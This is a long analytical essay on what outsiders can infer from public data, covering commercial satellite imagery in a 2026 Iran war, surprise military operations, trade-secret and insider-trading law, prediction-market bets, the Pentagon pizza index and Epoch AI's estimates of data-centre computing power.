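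Two American satellite companies denied supplying MizarVision's pictures. Vantor said it sells no imagery to Chinese entities. Planet Labs said MizarVision was not a customer and that it had checked that the firm's wartime pictures were not Planet's. Their denials made the European company Airbus the obvious suspect, and the chairman of the House Select Committee on China argued in a letter (2026) that Airbus was the likely source.

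The letter's main technical evidence is weak. A researcher simulated the paths of four Airbus satellites over 48 hours to find when at least one of them could have photographed Prince Sultan Air Base in daylight. The simulation produced two windows of about ten hours each, which is most of the daylight at that latitude in February. It would have produced the same windows whether or not Airbus took the picture, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. The case against Airbus therefore depends on ruling out everybody else, mostly because they denied it. Airbus denied it too, and said that the letter contained "many inaccuracies".

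Hu's point about the supply chain is sound regardless of who took the pictures, because a Chinese company's label on a picture does not show that a Chinese satellite took it.

### Did Iran use them?

In early April, Zwartz and Calderwood reported that American intelligence believed Iran's Revolutionary Guard was using MizarVision's pictures to help choose targets. Their source worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. A second unnamed American official, based in Australia, confirmed that the classified assessment existed. MizarVision did not answer the reporters' questions. China's foreign ministry replied that the pictures came from open sources and that publishing them was routine market practice.

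The DIA source stated as fact that the Revolutionary Guard was monitoring the posts. The source also said this "would have aided" Iran in ranking its targets, which sounds like a deduction. In support, the source observed that Iran later attacked specific equipment that the company had identified.

This match between posts and strikes is weak evidence, because MizarVision had labelled so much. By 1 March its posts covered bases in at least seven countries, and Iran could hardly have attacked American forces in the region without hitting something in the pictures. The choice of targets is inconclusive too. An Associated Press investigation, in Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), found that in the first two days Iran targeted the radars that detect incoming missiles. Any competent military staff would want to disable those first, and could have planned to do so years earlier.

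The Iranian strike most likely to be linked to MizarVision's work hit a movable radar at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan. The radar belonged to a THAAD battery, an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles. MizarVision had shown the battery before the war, and Iran hit the radar in the war's first two days. Old maps and long-standing plans are less useful against equipment that can move, so somebody, not necessarily MizarVision, probably gave Iran a recent position.

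The committee's letter gives more weight to a later attack. On 27 March, Iranian missiles and drones struck Prince Sultan, wounding at least twelve Americans and damaging at least five tankers and an E-3, the same types of aircraft that MizarVision had labelled in February. But Iran could not have learned from month-old pictures where those aircraft would be parked. The letter says the company kept posting newer pictures, but it does not show that any of them captured the damaged aircraft where Iran hit them.

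Iran had other suppliers. The Financial Times reported in April that the Revolutionary Guard had bought a satellite already in orbit from a Chinese company and used it against American forces. According to the summary in *Iran Used Chinese Spy Satellite To Target US Bases* (Johnson, Andringa and colleagues, 2026), the satellite may have collected targeting data for an earlier strike on Prince Sultan, on 14 March. CBS News said the Financial Times report drew on leaked Iranian military documents. Two American officials also told CBS that Iran had used imagery provided by China during the war.

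Russia was another probable source. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran reportedly used Russian satellites to target US bases in Middle East* relays a CNN report of this. The Space Review's *The Iranian use of space operations during Epic Fury* describes Russian help as highly likely, and notes that Iran's own Russian-built Khayyam satellite can show details about 70 centimetres across.

By March, Iran was launching less and aiming more selectively, at radars, tankers and communications. Can Kasapoglu, an analyst at the Hudson Institute, inferred from this change that Iran had outside help. The Associated Press's chronology somewhat weakens that inference, since Iran was already targeting radars in the first two days.

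MizarVision published the pictures before the strikes, and Iran later attacked many of the places in them. The claim that Iran's commanders relied on the pictures comes from unnamed officials. The American government's published position is more cautious than the leaked assessment. When the government imposed sanctions in May, the State Department's *Fact Sheet* said that MizarVision had "published open-source images" and that another Chinese company, The Earth Eye, had provided imagery to Iran.

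Iran had its own satellite and help from Russia, so it may have gained little from a company's social media posts. The posts could have been more useful to the militias Iran backs, which had no satellites and could read the labels for free.

Michael Dahm, a former American intelligence officer now at the Mitchell Institute, found it suspicious that a business would give away its product, and thought China's government might be paying for it. Pekingnology described the company as a start-up looking for publicity. The company said nothing about its suppliers, which helped its posts spread because readers could imagine that it had extraordinary capabilities of its own.

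### Labels that anyone can add to a map

Public maps can reveal what a building is used for, which satellite pictures often don't. In November 2026 Vandermeersch showed that Google Maps had dozens of labels for headquarters, living quarters, gyms and fuel points at four bases that Iran had attacked: Camp Buehring and Camp Arifjan in Kuwait, Muwaffaq Salti in Jordan and Al Udeid in Qatar.

At Camp Buehring, the labels named the main headquarters, a gym and a self-help facility, and Iranian strikes destroyed all three. Vandermeersch confirmed the headquarters label by matching the building's flagpoles and layout to a photograph the American military had published. Reviews of the gym indicated when it was busiest.

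None of this required AI, or even an analyst. People who lived on the bases had apparently done the labelling, as customers of a gym do anywhere, and so revealed how the bases worked.

The experts Vandermeersch consulted thought the labels could have helped Iran choose targets, but pointed out that Iran had other intelligence. The finding also starts from buildings that Iran hit. Showing that labels attracted missiles would require comparing labelled buildings with similar unlabelled ones, which Vandermeersch does not claim to have done. The Associated Press reported that Iran and its allies damaged or destroyed hundreds of structures at American sites from April to June alone. Some of those would have had labels by chance.

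### What Iran still didn't know

By the evening of 27 February, the public knew about the American force and many of its positions. The date, targets and plan were still secret, and MizarVision's commentary shows how little the pictures revealed about them. Shortly before the attack, MizarVision reported that American fighters were "all in position" but that it saw no sign of large-scale activity. It also expected that if Israel struck first, Israel would act alone. Ynet's *How Israel pulled off a second surprise against Iran* records both mistakes.

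The company had the facts about the aircraft largely right, but those facts did not indicate which day an attack would come. If a watcher is 80% sure of an attack within the next 30 days and has no reason to favour any particular day, the probability for each day is less than 3%. Once the fighters are in place, they look the same on the day before an attack as they did the previous week, so further pictures of them do little to narrow the date.

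The two governments worked to keep it that way. Israeli ministers received orders not to make visible preparations, such as buying food for the emergency command centres before the weekend. This was the kind of small domestic sign that the Purple Dragon teams had looked for in Vietnam. When asked about the timing, officials said truthfully that the attack would not come on Friday. It came on Saturday morning. According to Israeli intelligence, Iran had been expecting a night attack.

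The plan also changed too late for any earlier picture to reveal it. Israeli and American officers had always planned to kill Iran's most senior leaders in the opening strikes, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they changed the timing at the last minute after learning of a leadership meeting. The CIA had been tracking those leaders for months, according to Stars and Stripes (2026).

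According to Israeli defence officials quoted by the Albany Advertiser (2026), the Iranians met in daylight, above ground, at a known address, while much of the world was expecting an attack. These officials had every reason to make the operation sound brilliant. Still, Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, was at his official residence and died there, which is hard to explain if he knew what was coming that morning. Israeli officials called the attack a tactical surprise, not a strategic one.

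### Surprise in Kursk, Siberia, Fordow and Caracas

Other recent operations also achieved surprise under heavy observation, and in each the watchers had some of the facts.

On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed from the Sumy region into Russia's Kursk region, and within days they held hundreds of square kilometres. They had gathered on a border that Russian drones patrolled. The Guardian published papers that Ukraine said it had captured in Kursk, though the newspaper could not fully authenticate them. In the papers, Russian officers had been warning of a breakthrough at the border since January, and by June they were naming the town of Sudzha as the likely objective. Ukraine took Sudzha in August.

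If they are genuine, Russia had the evidence but misjudged it. The Ukrainian brigades in Sumy could have been there to defend the region, because Russia had attacked neighbouring Kharkiv in May and Ukrainian officials were saying openly that Sumy might be next. An invasion of Russia also seemed a strange choice for an army that was short of men and losing ground in the east. Ukraine told few of its own officers about the plan and did not tell Washington in advance.

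The preparations for Ukraine's drone strikes on Russian bomber bases on 1 June 2025 were even less visible. The bombers stood in the open and commercial satellites had photographed them for years, but Ukraine's security service hid its 117 small drones under the roofs of wooden cabins. Lorries carried the cabins to within range of the airfields, one of which was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. The drivers apparently did not know what they were carrying.

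Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials put the number at about 20, with perhaps ten destroyed. Lorries with cabins on the back are about equally common on Russian roads whether or not there is a plot, so seeing one had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Even a system that watched every road in Russia would have had no reason to flag them. Commercial imagery helped the attacker achieve surprise here, since the target was fixed and exposed and could be studied in advance, while the defender did not know where to look.

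Three weeks later, American B-2 bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant buried under a mountain at Fordow. Observers could have inferred almost everything about the strike except its timing. Israel had been bombing Iran for more than a week, and only the B-2 could deliver a bomb heavy enough to threaten Fordow. Satellite pictures showed lorries at the site's tunnel entrances two days before the strike, so Iran evidently expected an attack. But on 19 June the White House had announced that Trump would decide within two weeks whether to attack.

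On 21 June hobbyists and news organisations reported B-2s flying west over the Pacific, but those bombers were decoys. FlightGlobal reports that the Pentagon sent them to mislead people who were using flight-tracking software to watch the bombers' home base in Missouri, while the real strike force flew east over the Atlantic. Because the reports of westbound aircraft were correct, faster tracking would only have spread the misleading fact sooner. Software that compared observers' reports would not have exposed the decoys either, because the reports agreed.

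American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026 in a raid on his compound in Caracas that took a few hours. The build-up in the Caribbean had been public since August 2025, and by November it included the carrier Gerald R. Ford. MizarVision claims on its website to have tracked the escalation "months in advance". That may be true, but newspapers had also reported it. The same ships could have supported a blockade, air strikes, raids on suspected drug boats or a long bluff, and for months American forces mostly kept to the milder options.

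The Caracas operation also surprised China, whose companies were advertising their ability to detect such operations. Analysts quoted in the Washington Post's story took this as a sign that the companies were overstating their abilities. Dennis Wilder, formerly a senior CIA analyst on East Asia, speculated that Chinese intelligence was embarrassed and that publicising American deployments near Iran was a way to respond. The companies may still have tracked the ships well, because the secret was what Trump had decided to do with them.

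In all of these operations, the attackers either kept the decisive preparations very small or carried them out under cover of activity that had another explanation. This is to be expected from likelihood ratios, because hiding a signal has the same effect on an observer's odds as making it equally likely under an innocent explanation. The second is often easier for a large force.

### The argument over the "transparent battlefield"

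Many soldiers and analysts now describe the battlefield as transparent. Jared Martin, a former American intelligence analyst, argues in *The End of Battlefield Secrets* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that phones, social media and commercial sensors have greatly reduced "the value of secrecy alone". Martin says the advantage goes to whoever processes public data fastest, and that special forces who wait for classified confirmation will lose to opponents who don't. The main evidence comes from Ukraine, where commanders used public images and posts to find Russian troops before conventional intelligence could confirm the reports.

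Ullah draws a similar conclusion from the Iran war. A Chinese company published many movements that the American military classified, so armies must now assume they cannot hide anything visible from orbit. Ullah accepts that public evidence does not show whether the posts guided Iran's strikes, but considers the exposure important either way.

The losses support this argument as it applies to fixed bases. According to the Associated Press, Iran and its allies had damaged 26 sites with more than 115 strikes by the end of August, and Washington had moved substantial forces out of the Gulf. Another article in Small Wars Journal (2026) concludes that such bases are becoming liabilities, though it attributes this partly to cheap drones, accurate missiles and a shortage of interceptors. The bases' visibility had been tolerable when Iran had little ability to attack them.

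Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, has long argued that new technology has not transformed land warfare. In a 2023 essay in Foreign Affairs, he pointed out that losses in Ukraine were comparable to those of the world wars, and that armies which disperse, dig in and use cover can still survive and sometimes advance. On this view, better sensors make carelessness more dangerous, but a skilful army can still avoid being seen. The Kursk attack a year later fits that argument well.

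An older objection is that warning signs are hard to interpret. In a 1962 study of Pearl Harbor, the historian Roberta Wohlstetter argued that American officials had plenty of signs of a Japanese attack but could not pick them out from the many that pointed elsewhere. The captured papers from Kursk suggest a similar failure. AI can find and label more signs, but some of those will also point elsewhere.

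Ryan Finnerty of FlightGlobal, taking a middle position, thinks secrecy and deception can still protect the movements of bombers and carriers, but expects troops to have a much harder time crossing a closely watched area or defending an air base. The Iran war supports Finnerty's view on air bases. The view on carriers has less support, since MizarVision was posting their positions before the war, although an old position is of limited use against a moving ship.

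Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different kinds of secrets. Martin and Ullah mostly describe the loss of secrecy about where forces are, and they have the better evidence on that. The surprises of 2024 to 2026 show that governments can still hide when they will act and what they intend. They do not show how often an attempt at surprise succeeds, because plans that leaked or that commanders abandoned seldom become widely known.

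In June 2023 Ukraine launched a long-advertised offensive in the south but failed to break through the trenches and minefields that Russia had spent months building in full view of commercial satellites. In August 2024 it sent a smaller force across a poorly defended border into Russia's Kursk region and succeeded within days. But once there, its troops were as visible to Russia as any others, and by spring 2025 Russia had driven them out of nearly all the ground they had taken.

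## 1970 to 2026: Markets, shipping records and company secrets

Companies also have secrets that aircraft and satellites can expose, but unlike armies, they can sue the observer. On 19 March 1969, two photographers, Rolfe and Gary Christopher, took sixteen aerial photographs of a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Beaumont, Texas. They refused to name the client who had hired them. The plant would make methanol by a secret, unpatented process. Parts of the plant were still visible from above, and DuPont argued that a skilled person could deduce the process from the photographs.

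The Christophers replied that they had flown in public airspace, had not trespassed and had broken no promise to anyone. In *E.I. duPont deNemours Co. v. Christopher*, Judge Goldberg (1970) ruled for a federal appeals court that they could still be liable, because aerial photography was an "improper means" of learning the secret. A rival may take a finished product apart or discover the process through its own research, but it may not avoid that work by taking the process from an owner who is making reasonable efforts to hide it. Those efforts did not have to include a roof over the unfinished plant, which would have been an enormous expense "to prevent nothing more than a school boy's trick".

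The court decided only that DuPont had a valid claim, so it never tested whether anyone could have worked out the process from sixteen photographs. It still allowed companies to observe their rivals in ordinary ways, such as checking their prices and examining their products, and to expect them to put up normal fences and roofs.

### What counts as "readily ascertainable"

The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Kilpatrick's *Gen AI* gives a further requirement, that the information be valuable because it is neither generally known nor "readily ascertainable through proper means". If a rival could identify a company's main supplier from public records in ten minutes, the supplier's name is probably not a trade secret, but it might be if the search would take a year. AI can shorten a year-long search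 to an afternoon, so the company may lose its legal protection without disclosing anything new.

Lawyers do not yet know how far this will go. The law firm Troutman (2026) calls the phrase "a fast-moving target in the AI age". Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, ask what information, if any, AI could not readily ascertain. Sarah Tishler, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics*, recalls that people in the 1990s expected the internet to destroy trade secrets. Instead it raised the standard for protection, and Tishler expects AI to do the same.

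Some courts have gone the other way and treated large-scale collection itself as improper. In Compulife Software v. Newman (2020), a program had scraped more than 43 million insurance quotes from a free public website. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper, even though each quote was public, because no human could have collected so many. Israel Desks' *December Edition 2025* (2025) suggests that courts may continue to protect information that people can reach only with advanced technology. This argument would help companies against AI for a while, but it weakens as the technology becomes common.

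Satellites raise the same difficulty. Goldberg wanted to protect companies from spying that they could not reasonably have anticipated or prevented. DuPont had no reason to expect the Christophers' plane, but any company building a plant today can expect satellites to photograph it. A judge could hold that the company should have planned for this, or that a temporary roof is still too much to ask. In Dow Chemical v. United States (1986), the Supreme Court let a government agency photograph a chemical plant from a plane without a warrant. It suggested that a warrant might be needed to use equipment "not generally available to the public", such as satellite technology, but satellite pictures have since gone on general sale.

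### The mosaic that investors may build

American securities law forbids trading on important non-public information disclosed in breach of a duty. Under the mosaic doctrine, however, an analyst may combine public facts with private facts too minor to matter to investors on their own, and trade on the conclusion even if it is important and nobody else has reached it. An analyst might count the lorries leaving a factory, ask a supplier whether orders have slowed, and conclude that the quarter's sales will disappoint. If a company insider leaks the sales figure itself, trading on it is illegal, even if the analyst has also done this research.

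Raj Rajaratnam, the founder of the hedge fund Galleon, relied on this doctrine at trial in 2011. SEC Actions' *The Verdict in the Rajaratnam Insider Trading Case* describes how the defence presented stacks of research reports and expert testimony to show that Galleon's trades came from a mosaic. Prosecutors played more than 40 FBI recordings. In one from July 2008, a contact warned Rajaratnam that the internet company Akamai was about to lower its forecast and said, "I just got a tip from my guy." According to FA Magazine's *Rajaratnam Gets 11-Year Prison Term for Insider Trading*, a cooperating witness said that research was like doing homework, while getting the number from an insider was like cheating on the test. After 12 days of deliberation, the jury convicted Rajaratnam on all 14 counts.

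Smythe (2011), in *Raj Verdict Deals A Blow To Mosaic Defense*, reported that lawyers saw the verdict as a setback for the mosaic doctrine. Sidley's *The Raj Rajaratnam Conviction* (2011) attributed the verdict largely to unusual facts and held that sound defences had survived. Sidley's reading is more convincing, because the jury rejected Rajaratnam's account of where his information came from and did not change the doctrine. A large hedge fund has extensive research on a company like Akamai whether or not it also has a tip, so the research was almost no evidence either way, while the recordings were very strong evidence of a tip.

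According to Courthouse News, prosecutors also argued that the recordings showed Rajaratnam creating an "e-mail trail" to mislead investigators. A language model can now write a plausible research file for any trade in minutes, so courts will probably give such files less weight in future trials and rely more on records of who spoke to whom.

### Counting cars from orbit

Sam Walton, who founded Walmart, used to fly over car parks to see how well shops were doing. In 2011 RS Metrics began selling car counts from satellite pictures of car parks. Software counted the cars, and people checked the results. *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) studied seven years of this data, covering 67,078 stores belonging to 44 large American retailers.

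For each retailer, the researchers compared how full its car parks were with the same quarter a year earlier. Across 1,210 Target stores, cars filled 26.4% of the spaces in the third quarter of 2016, down from 26.9%. A single picture is poor evidence, since the satellite passes at about the same time each day and trees or clouds can hide cars. But over thousands of pictures, the counts helped predict sales, even after they allowed for the previous quarter's sales growth and the retailer's share price.

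The researchers then tested a strategy of buying shares in the 25% of retailers whose car parks had filled up the most and betting against the 25% whose car parks had emptied the most. Over the three days around the companies' results, the first group beat comparable shares by 1.66% and the second fell short by 3.10%, a gap of 4.76%. These returns do not account for the price of the data, which was hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

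These averages are much less informative about any one company. The returns on these shares around results typically varied by almost 10% in either direction. If they followed a bell curve, a bet against a single retailer with emptying car parks would have made money about 63% of the time. That is good enough for a fund that bets on dozens of retailers, but too unreliable for a rival who wants to know one retailer's sales.

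The gains went to the few investors who could afford the pictures. Short sellers, who profit when a share falls, sharply increased their positions in the five trading days before bad results, while individual investors were buying the same shares. Prices hardly moved until the announcement. Katona and colleagues found no detectable improvement, on average, in how quickly prices reflected the news, although an improvement emerged over the years as more investors adopted such data. Investors who buy the data can therefore learn a company's secret some time before the public can infer it from the share price.

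Cloud cover provides better evidence that the satellite images themselves matter. Satellites can estimate how much oil is in storage, but less accurately when the sky is overcast. Katona and colleagues cite a study by Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon, who found that oil prices react more to the American government's inventory figures in cloudy weeks. In clear weeks, traders apparently already know more about how much oil is in storage. The difference is hard to explain any other way because traders don't control the weather.

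More data does not always improve judgment. Grider's *What the Number of Cars on Retailers' Parking Lots Tells* describes research that found Wall Street analysts gave too much weight to how crowded their local car parks were.

### Shipments, jobs, patents and jets

Other records are more useful for learning what a company plans to do. American customs manifests often name the importer, the supplier and the goods in a sea shipment, and data companies resell these records. Job advertisements list the skills a company lacks. Patent applications usually become public 18 months after filing, though companies patent many things they never make. Aircraft transponders can show which cities a company's jet has visited.

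Import records exposed the scale of an Apple project in early 2014. Apple had paid a supplier, GT Advanced Technologies, to make sapphire at a new plant in Mesa, Arizona, without saying what the material was for. The analyst Matt Margolis found shipments of more than 500 furnaces and estimated that they could produce sapphire for over 100 million phone screens a year. The plant was indeed enormous, and GT's bankruptcy later that year revealed some 2,000 furnaces. Many people concluded that the next iPhone would have a sapphire screen, but it had a glass one. GT had failed to produce enough good sapphire, which no one could have predicted from the shipping records.

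A flight exposed a deal in April 2019, when Occidental Petroleum was trying to outbid Chevron for another oil company, Anadarko. The research firm Gordon Haskett told clients that an Occidental jet had been to Omaha, Nebraska, where Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway is based. Within days Berkshire announced that it would put $10 billion into the bid. An oil company in need of cash has few other reasons to visit Omaha, whereas a flight to New York would have meant little because executives go there for many reasons.

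There is less evidence on how well AI does this kind of work. Katona and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cao, Jiang and others in which satellite data let human analysts forecast earnings more accurately than an AI algorithm. That algorithm was much weaker than current models, but no system in Al Ameen's test could name the firm a company was planning to buy. Records such as flight logs may help more with identifying the firm than better reading of what companies write.

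### Prices that reveal state secrets

Share prices can also reveal what a government is doing. In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, tried to identify the fuel in the new hydrogen bombs. He compared the share prices of companies that produced the likely materials, and Lithium Corporation of America stood out. The bombs did use lithium, and RAND quickly suppressed his paper. The economist Joseph Newhard repeated the analysis in 2014 and found that Lithium Corporation's shares had risen 48% within three weeks of the Castle Bravo bomb test on 1 March 1954, and 461% over the year.

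The prices do not show who was buying. Investors might have worked out the connection from public news about the lithium business, or people who knew about the bomb might have been trading on that knowledge.

The same question arises with prediction markets, where the secrets are more specific. On sites such as Polymarket, people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 8 cents implies a probability of about 8%. In late 2025, people could buy contracts on whether American forces would be in Venezuela by 31 January 2026, and on whether President Nicolás Maduro would be out of power by the same date.

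Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army special forces soldier, allegedly helped plan the raid that captured Maduro on 3 January 2026. Prosecutors say Van Dyke opened a Polymarket account on about 26 December, made 13 bets worth a little over $33,000, and won about $409,881. Three days after the raid, Van Dyke asked Polymarket to delete the account, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information*. The charges against Van Dyke were the first American criminal charges over prediction-market bets, according to The Public's Radio's *U.S. soldier charged with suspected Polymarket insider trading over Maduro raid*. Van Dyke pleaded not guilty, and jury selection began on 7 December 2026.

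Even with these bets, the raid was hard to predict from the price. If the alleged figures are right, the winning contracts cost less than 8 cents on average, so traders still considered these events unlikely while Van Dyke was buying. The account itself was a stronger signal, because it was new and every bet was on the same side of closely related questions. Polymarket's trades are public, so software could have flagged the account before the raid. But to judge how reliable such a flag is, an observer would also need to count the new accounts that make similar bets and lose, and those seldom make the news.

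The same caution applies to bets on the Iran war. Golden reports in *U.S. soldier charged with using classified intel* that new Polymarket accounts won hundreds of thousands of dollars on well-timed bets about whether the United States and Iran would reach a ceasefire on 7 April. Precise bets by several new accounts are suspicious, but outsiders can guess at a ceasefire from public diplomacy, and these accounts drew attention because they won.

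### Separating public news from inside knowledge

A price that sums up public facts may be accurate and still add nothing to what an intelligence service already knows. If the price of a contract on an attack rises from 5 cents to 15, the implied odds move from 1:19 to 3:17, equivalent to evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.4. But if the price rose because newspapers reported that a carrier had sailed, someone who has read those reports should not count the rise as additional evidence.

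A price rise without any news is more interesting, especially if it comes from a few new accounts that bet on nothing else. An insider might be behind it, but so might a reckless gambler or a government trying to mislead its enemy. In a market with little money in it, a government could create a false alarm for a few thousand dollars, far less than it would cost to send decoy bombers across the Pacific.

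Some economists, including Robin Hanson, an early advocate of prediction markets, have defended letting insiders trade because their bets make prices more accurate. That accuracy is harmful when the bets concern military secrets, since accurate prices in a market on the date of a raid would warn the target.

Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill in January 2026 to restrict trading by federal officials with inside knowledge, and in April the White House warned staff not to bet on private information. In court, Van Dyke's lawyers argued that the contracts were not swaps, the type of financial contract on which the federal commodities charges depend. Prosecutors answered that contracts on Maduro's capture "are inherently economic" (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The judge let the case proceed. The defence also plans to argue that such bets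 by soldiers were not widely regarded as illegal or improper (ABC News, 2026, *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets*).

In June 2026, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, proposed curbs on bets about war and terrorism. Its final rule of 4 December replaces blanket bans with a two-step public-interest test (Gayed, *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, 2026). War is one of five listed activities, and after a 90-day review the agency can block a contract that it finds contrary to the public interest (EconoTimes, *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts*, 2026).

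A separate rule may do more to deter insiders. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that from 29 January 2027, exchanges must collect data on traders' identities. An insider who has to give a real name takes a greater risk, and investigators can compare the names with lists of people who knew about an operation. This works only on exchanges that comply with American rules, and an insider could still ask a friend to place the bet.

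### The Pentagon pizza index

The Pentagon pizza index, which is free to follow, is based on the idea that officials working late before a military operation order pizza, so nearby pizza shops become unusually busy. It dates to 1990, when Frank Meeks, who owned Domino's franchises around Washington, noticed a jump in orders from the CIA and the Pentagon the day before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Since August 2024, an account called Pentagon Pizza Report has tracked the shops with Google's "popular times" data, which uses customers' phones to estimate how busy a place is.

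The account became famous in June 2025. At 6:59 p.m. on 12 June, nearly all the pizza shops close to the Pentagon were busier than usual, and about an hour later Israel attacked Iran. Nine days later, a nearby Papa John's was busy a few hours before American bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites. Washingtonian's *Did Busy Pizza Shops Really Predict US Airstrikes on Iran?* (2025) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk as saying "I wouldn't say it's reliable", though he thought the method could conceivably work.

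Two hits are easy to get by chance. If four pizza shops are each unusually busy one evening in ten, for reasons unrelated to the Pentagon or to one another, at least one will be unusually busy on 34% of evenings. If there are four major operations in a year, the chance that at least one follows such an evening is 81%, and the chance that two or more do is 43%.

Suppose the index does work, and a shop is busy before 60% of operations but on only 34% of other evenings. With four operations a year, the chance of one on any given evening is about 1.1%, and a busy pizza shop raises it to 1.9%. An adversary who went on alert every time the shop was busy would be wrong on about 98% of those evenings.

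The account also reports how busy a nearby bar is, on the theory that it empties when officials have to work. The New Arab's *What is the Pentagon Pizza Meter* notes that the bar was unusually quiet on the night Israel attacked, which the account took as confirmation. A few days later, the bar was reportedly packed while the National Security Council was discussing whether to join the war. Followers who remember only the quiet night will overestimate the bar's value as a signal.

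A fair test would require fixing the shops, the threshold for "busy" and the list of operations in advance, then scoring every evening, including the uneventful ones. It would also have to show that the index provides information that the news does not. On 11 June 2025, the day before the first famous hit, the State Department publicly ordered non-essential staff to leave its embassy in Baghdad, so people following the news already knew that officials in Washington might be working late.

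## 2023 to 2026: What outsiders can work out about frontier AI development

In March 2023 OpenAI published a technical report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, its hardware and the amount of computing used to train it. OpenAI cited competition and safety as the reasons. Three years earlier, it had disclosed that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and had estimated the computing used to train it. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the earlier openness had been wrong. In May 2023 Google withheld the size of its PaLM 2 model.

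Companies have since begun to publish a few measurements of their own choosing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text. Kaplan responded on 4 December with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and observed that labs rarely share such data. Outsiders have to estimate most of the rest, and have had the most success with the buildings.

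### From cooling fans to chips

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, and the machines that remove the heat usually stand outdoors or on the roof. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses those machines to estimate how much computing power a building contains. Jean-Stanislas Denain, then a researcher there, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the institute does this because insiders have a lot of proprietary data about AI that many other people lack.

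Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a procedure that starts with finding the site. News reports, company announcements and social media posts often give a rough location. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land. They found large buildings there and matched them to an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana.

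A data centre looks much like a warehouse from above. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a report from the Federation of American Scientists, lists three signs that together suggest a data centre: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators beside the building, and an electrical substation. Trucks and loading bays along the edges suggest a warehouse. These signs vary by country, and substations in China and the United Arab Emirates, for example, are often indoors.

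Permits add details that a picture cannot show. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an American operator normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number of generators and the power of each. The application may also include blueprints, the number of buildings planned and the owner's name. Generator capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but it is much lower at a growing share of the largest AI sites, so the researchers check it against other evidence.

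They then count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into cooling capacity. From there,

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers. The overhead is there because the cooling also has to remove heat from lighting and power supplies. Multiplying IT power by another factor, usually 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, gives the power of the whole facility. The last step is

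number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead).

These two overheads cover the memory, networking and other equipment that the chips need. For one common Nvidia system, their product is 1.74. With those overheads, a site with 100 megawatts (MW) of IT power could power about 48,000 chips that draw 1.2 kilowatts each. If each chip is 2.5 times as fast as Nvidia's H100, the site has about 120,000 H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses to compare chips.

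Satellite images don't show which chips are inside a data center. If the owner hasn't disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from estimates of which company bought which chips, and assumes that the chips go into service about three months after sale. The final figure combines a physical measurement with a guess based on sales records.

### How accurate are the estimates?

At one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model put their combined capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit document gave the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By an industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to 4,396 watts of cooling, so

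144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW.

The two figures differ by less than 1%. Epoch AI has been able to compare its model with a true cooling capacity in only one other case, and the match was also close. Where it could compare the model only with another estimate, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of that estimate.

These results are less impressive than they look because Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing larger errors on the same reference data. A fairer test would use sites that weren't used to adjust the model. Epoch AI's own analysis suggests that 80% of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 MW for the whole site, so the true figure is probably between about 170 and 330 MW.

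An estimate of computing capacity can depend more on the guess about chips than on the count of fans. Epoch AI expects Omaha's IT power to grow by two-thirds by the third quarter of 2028, but its computing capacity to more than quadruple, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents. Most of that increase has to come from newer chips, which no one can see from above.

The largest published error came from misidentifying equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated power use at 1.5 gigawatts, as much as a large power station produces. They caught the error because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power, but they might have missed a mistake that made a site look 50% too large.

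Using several sources helps catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. The estimates are probably not fully independent, since a company statement and a permit can both be based on the same plan.

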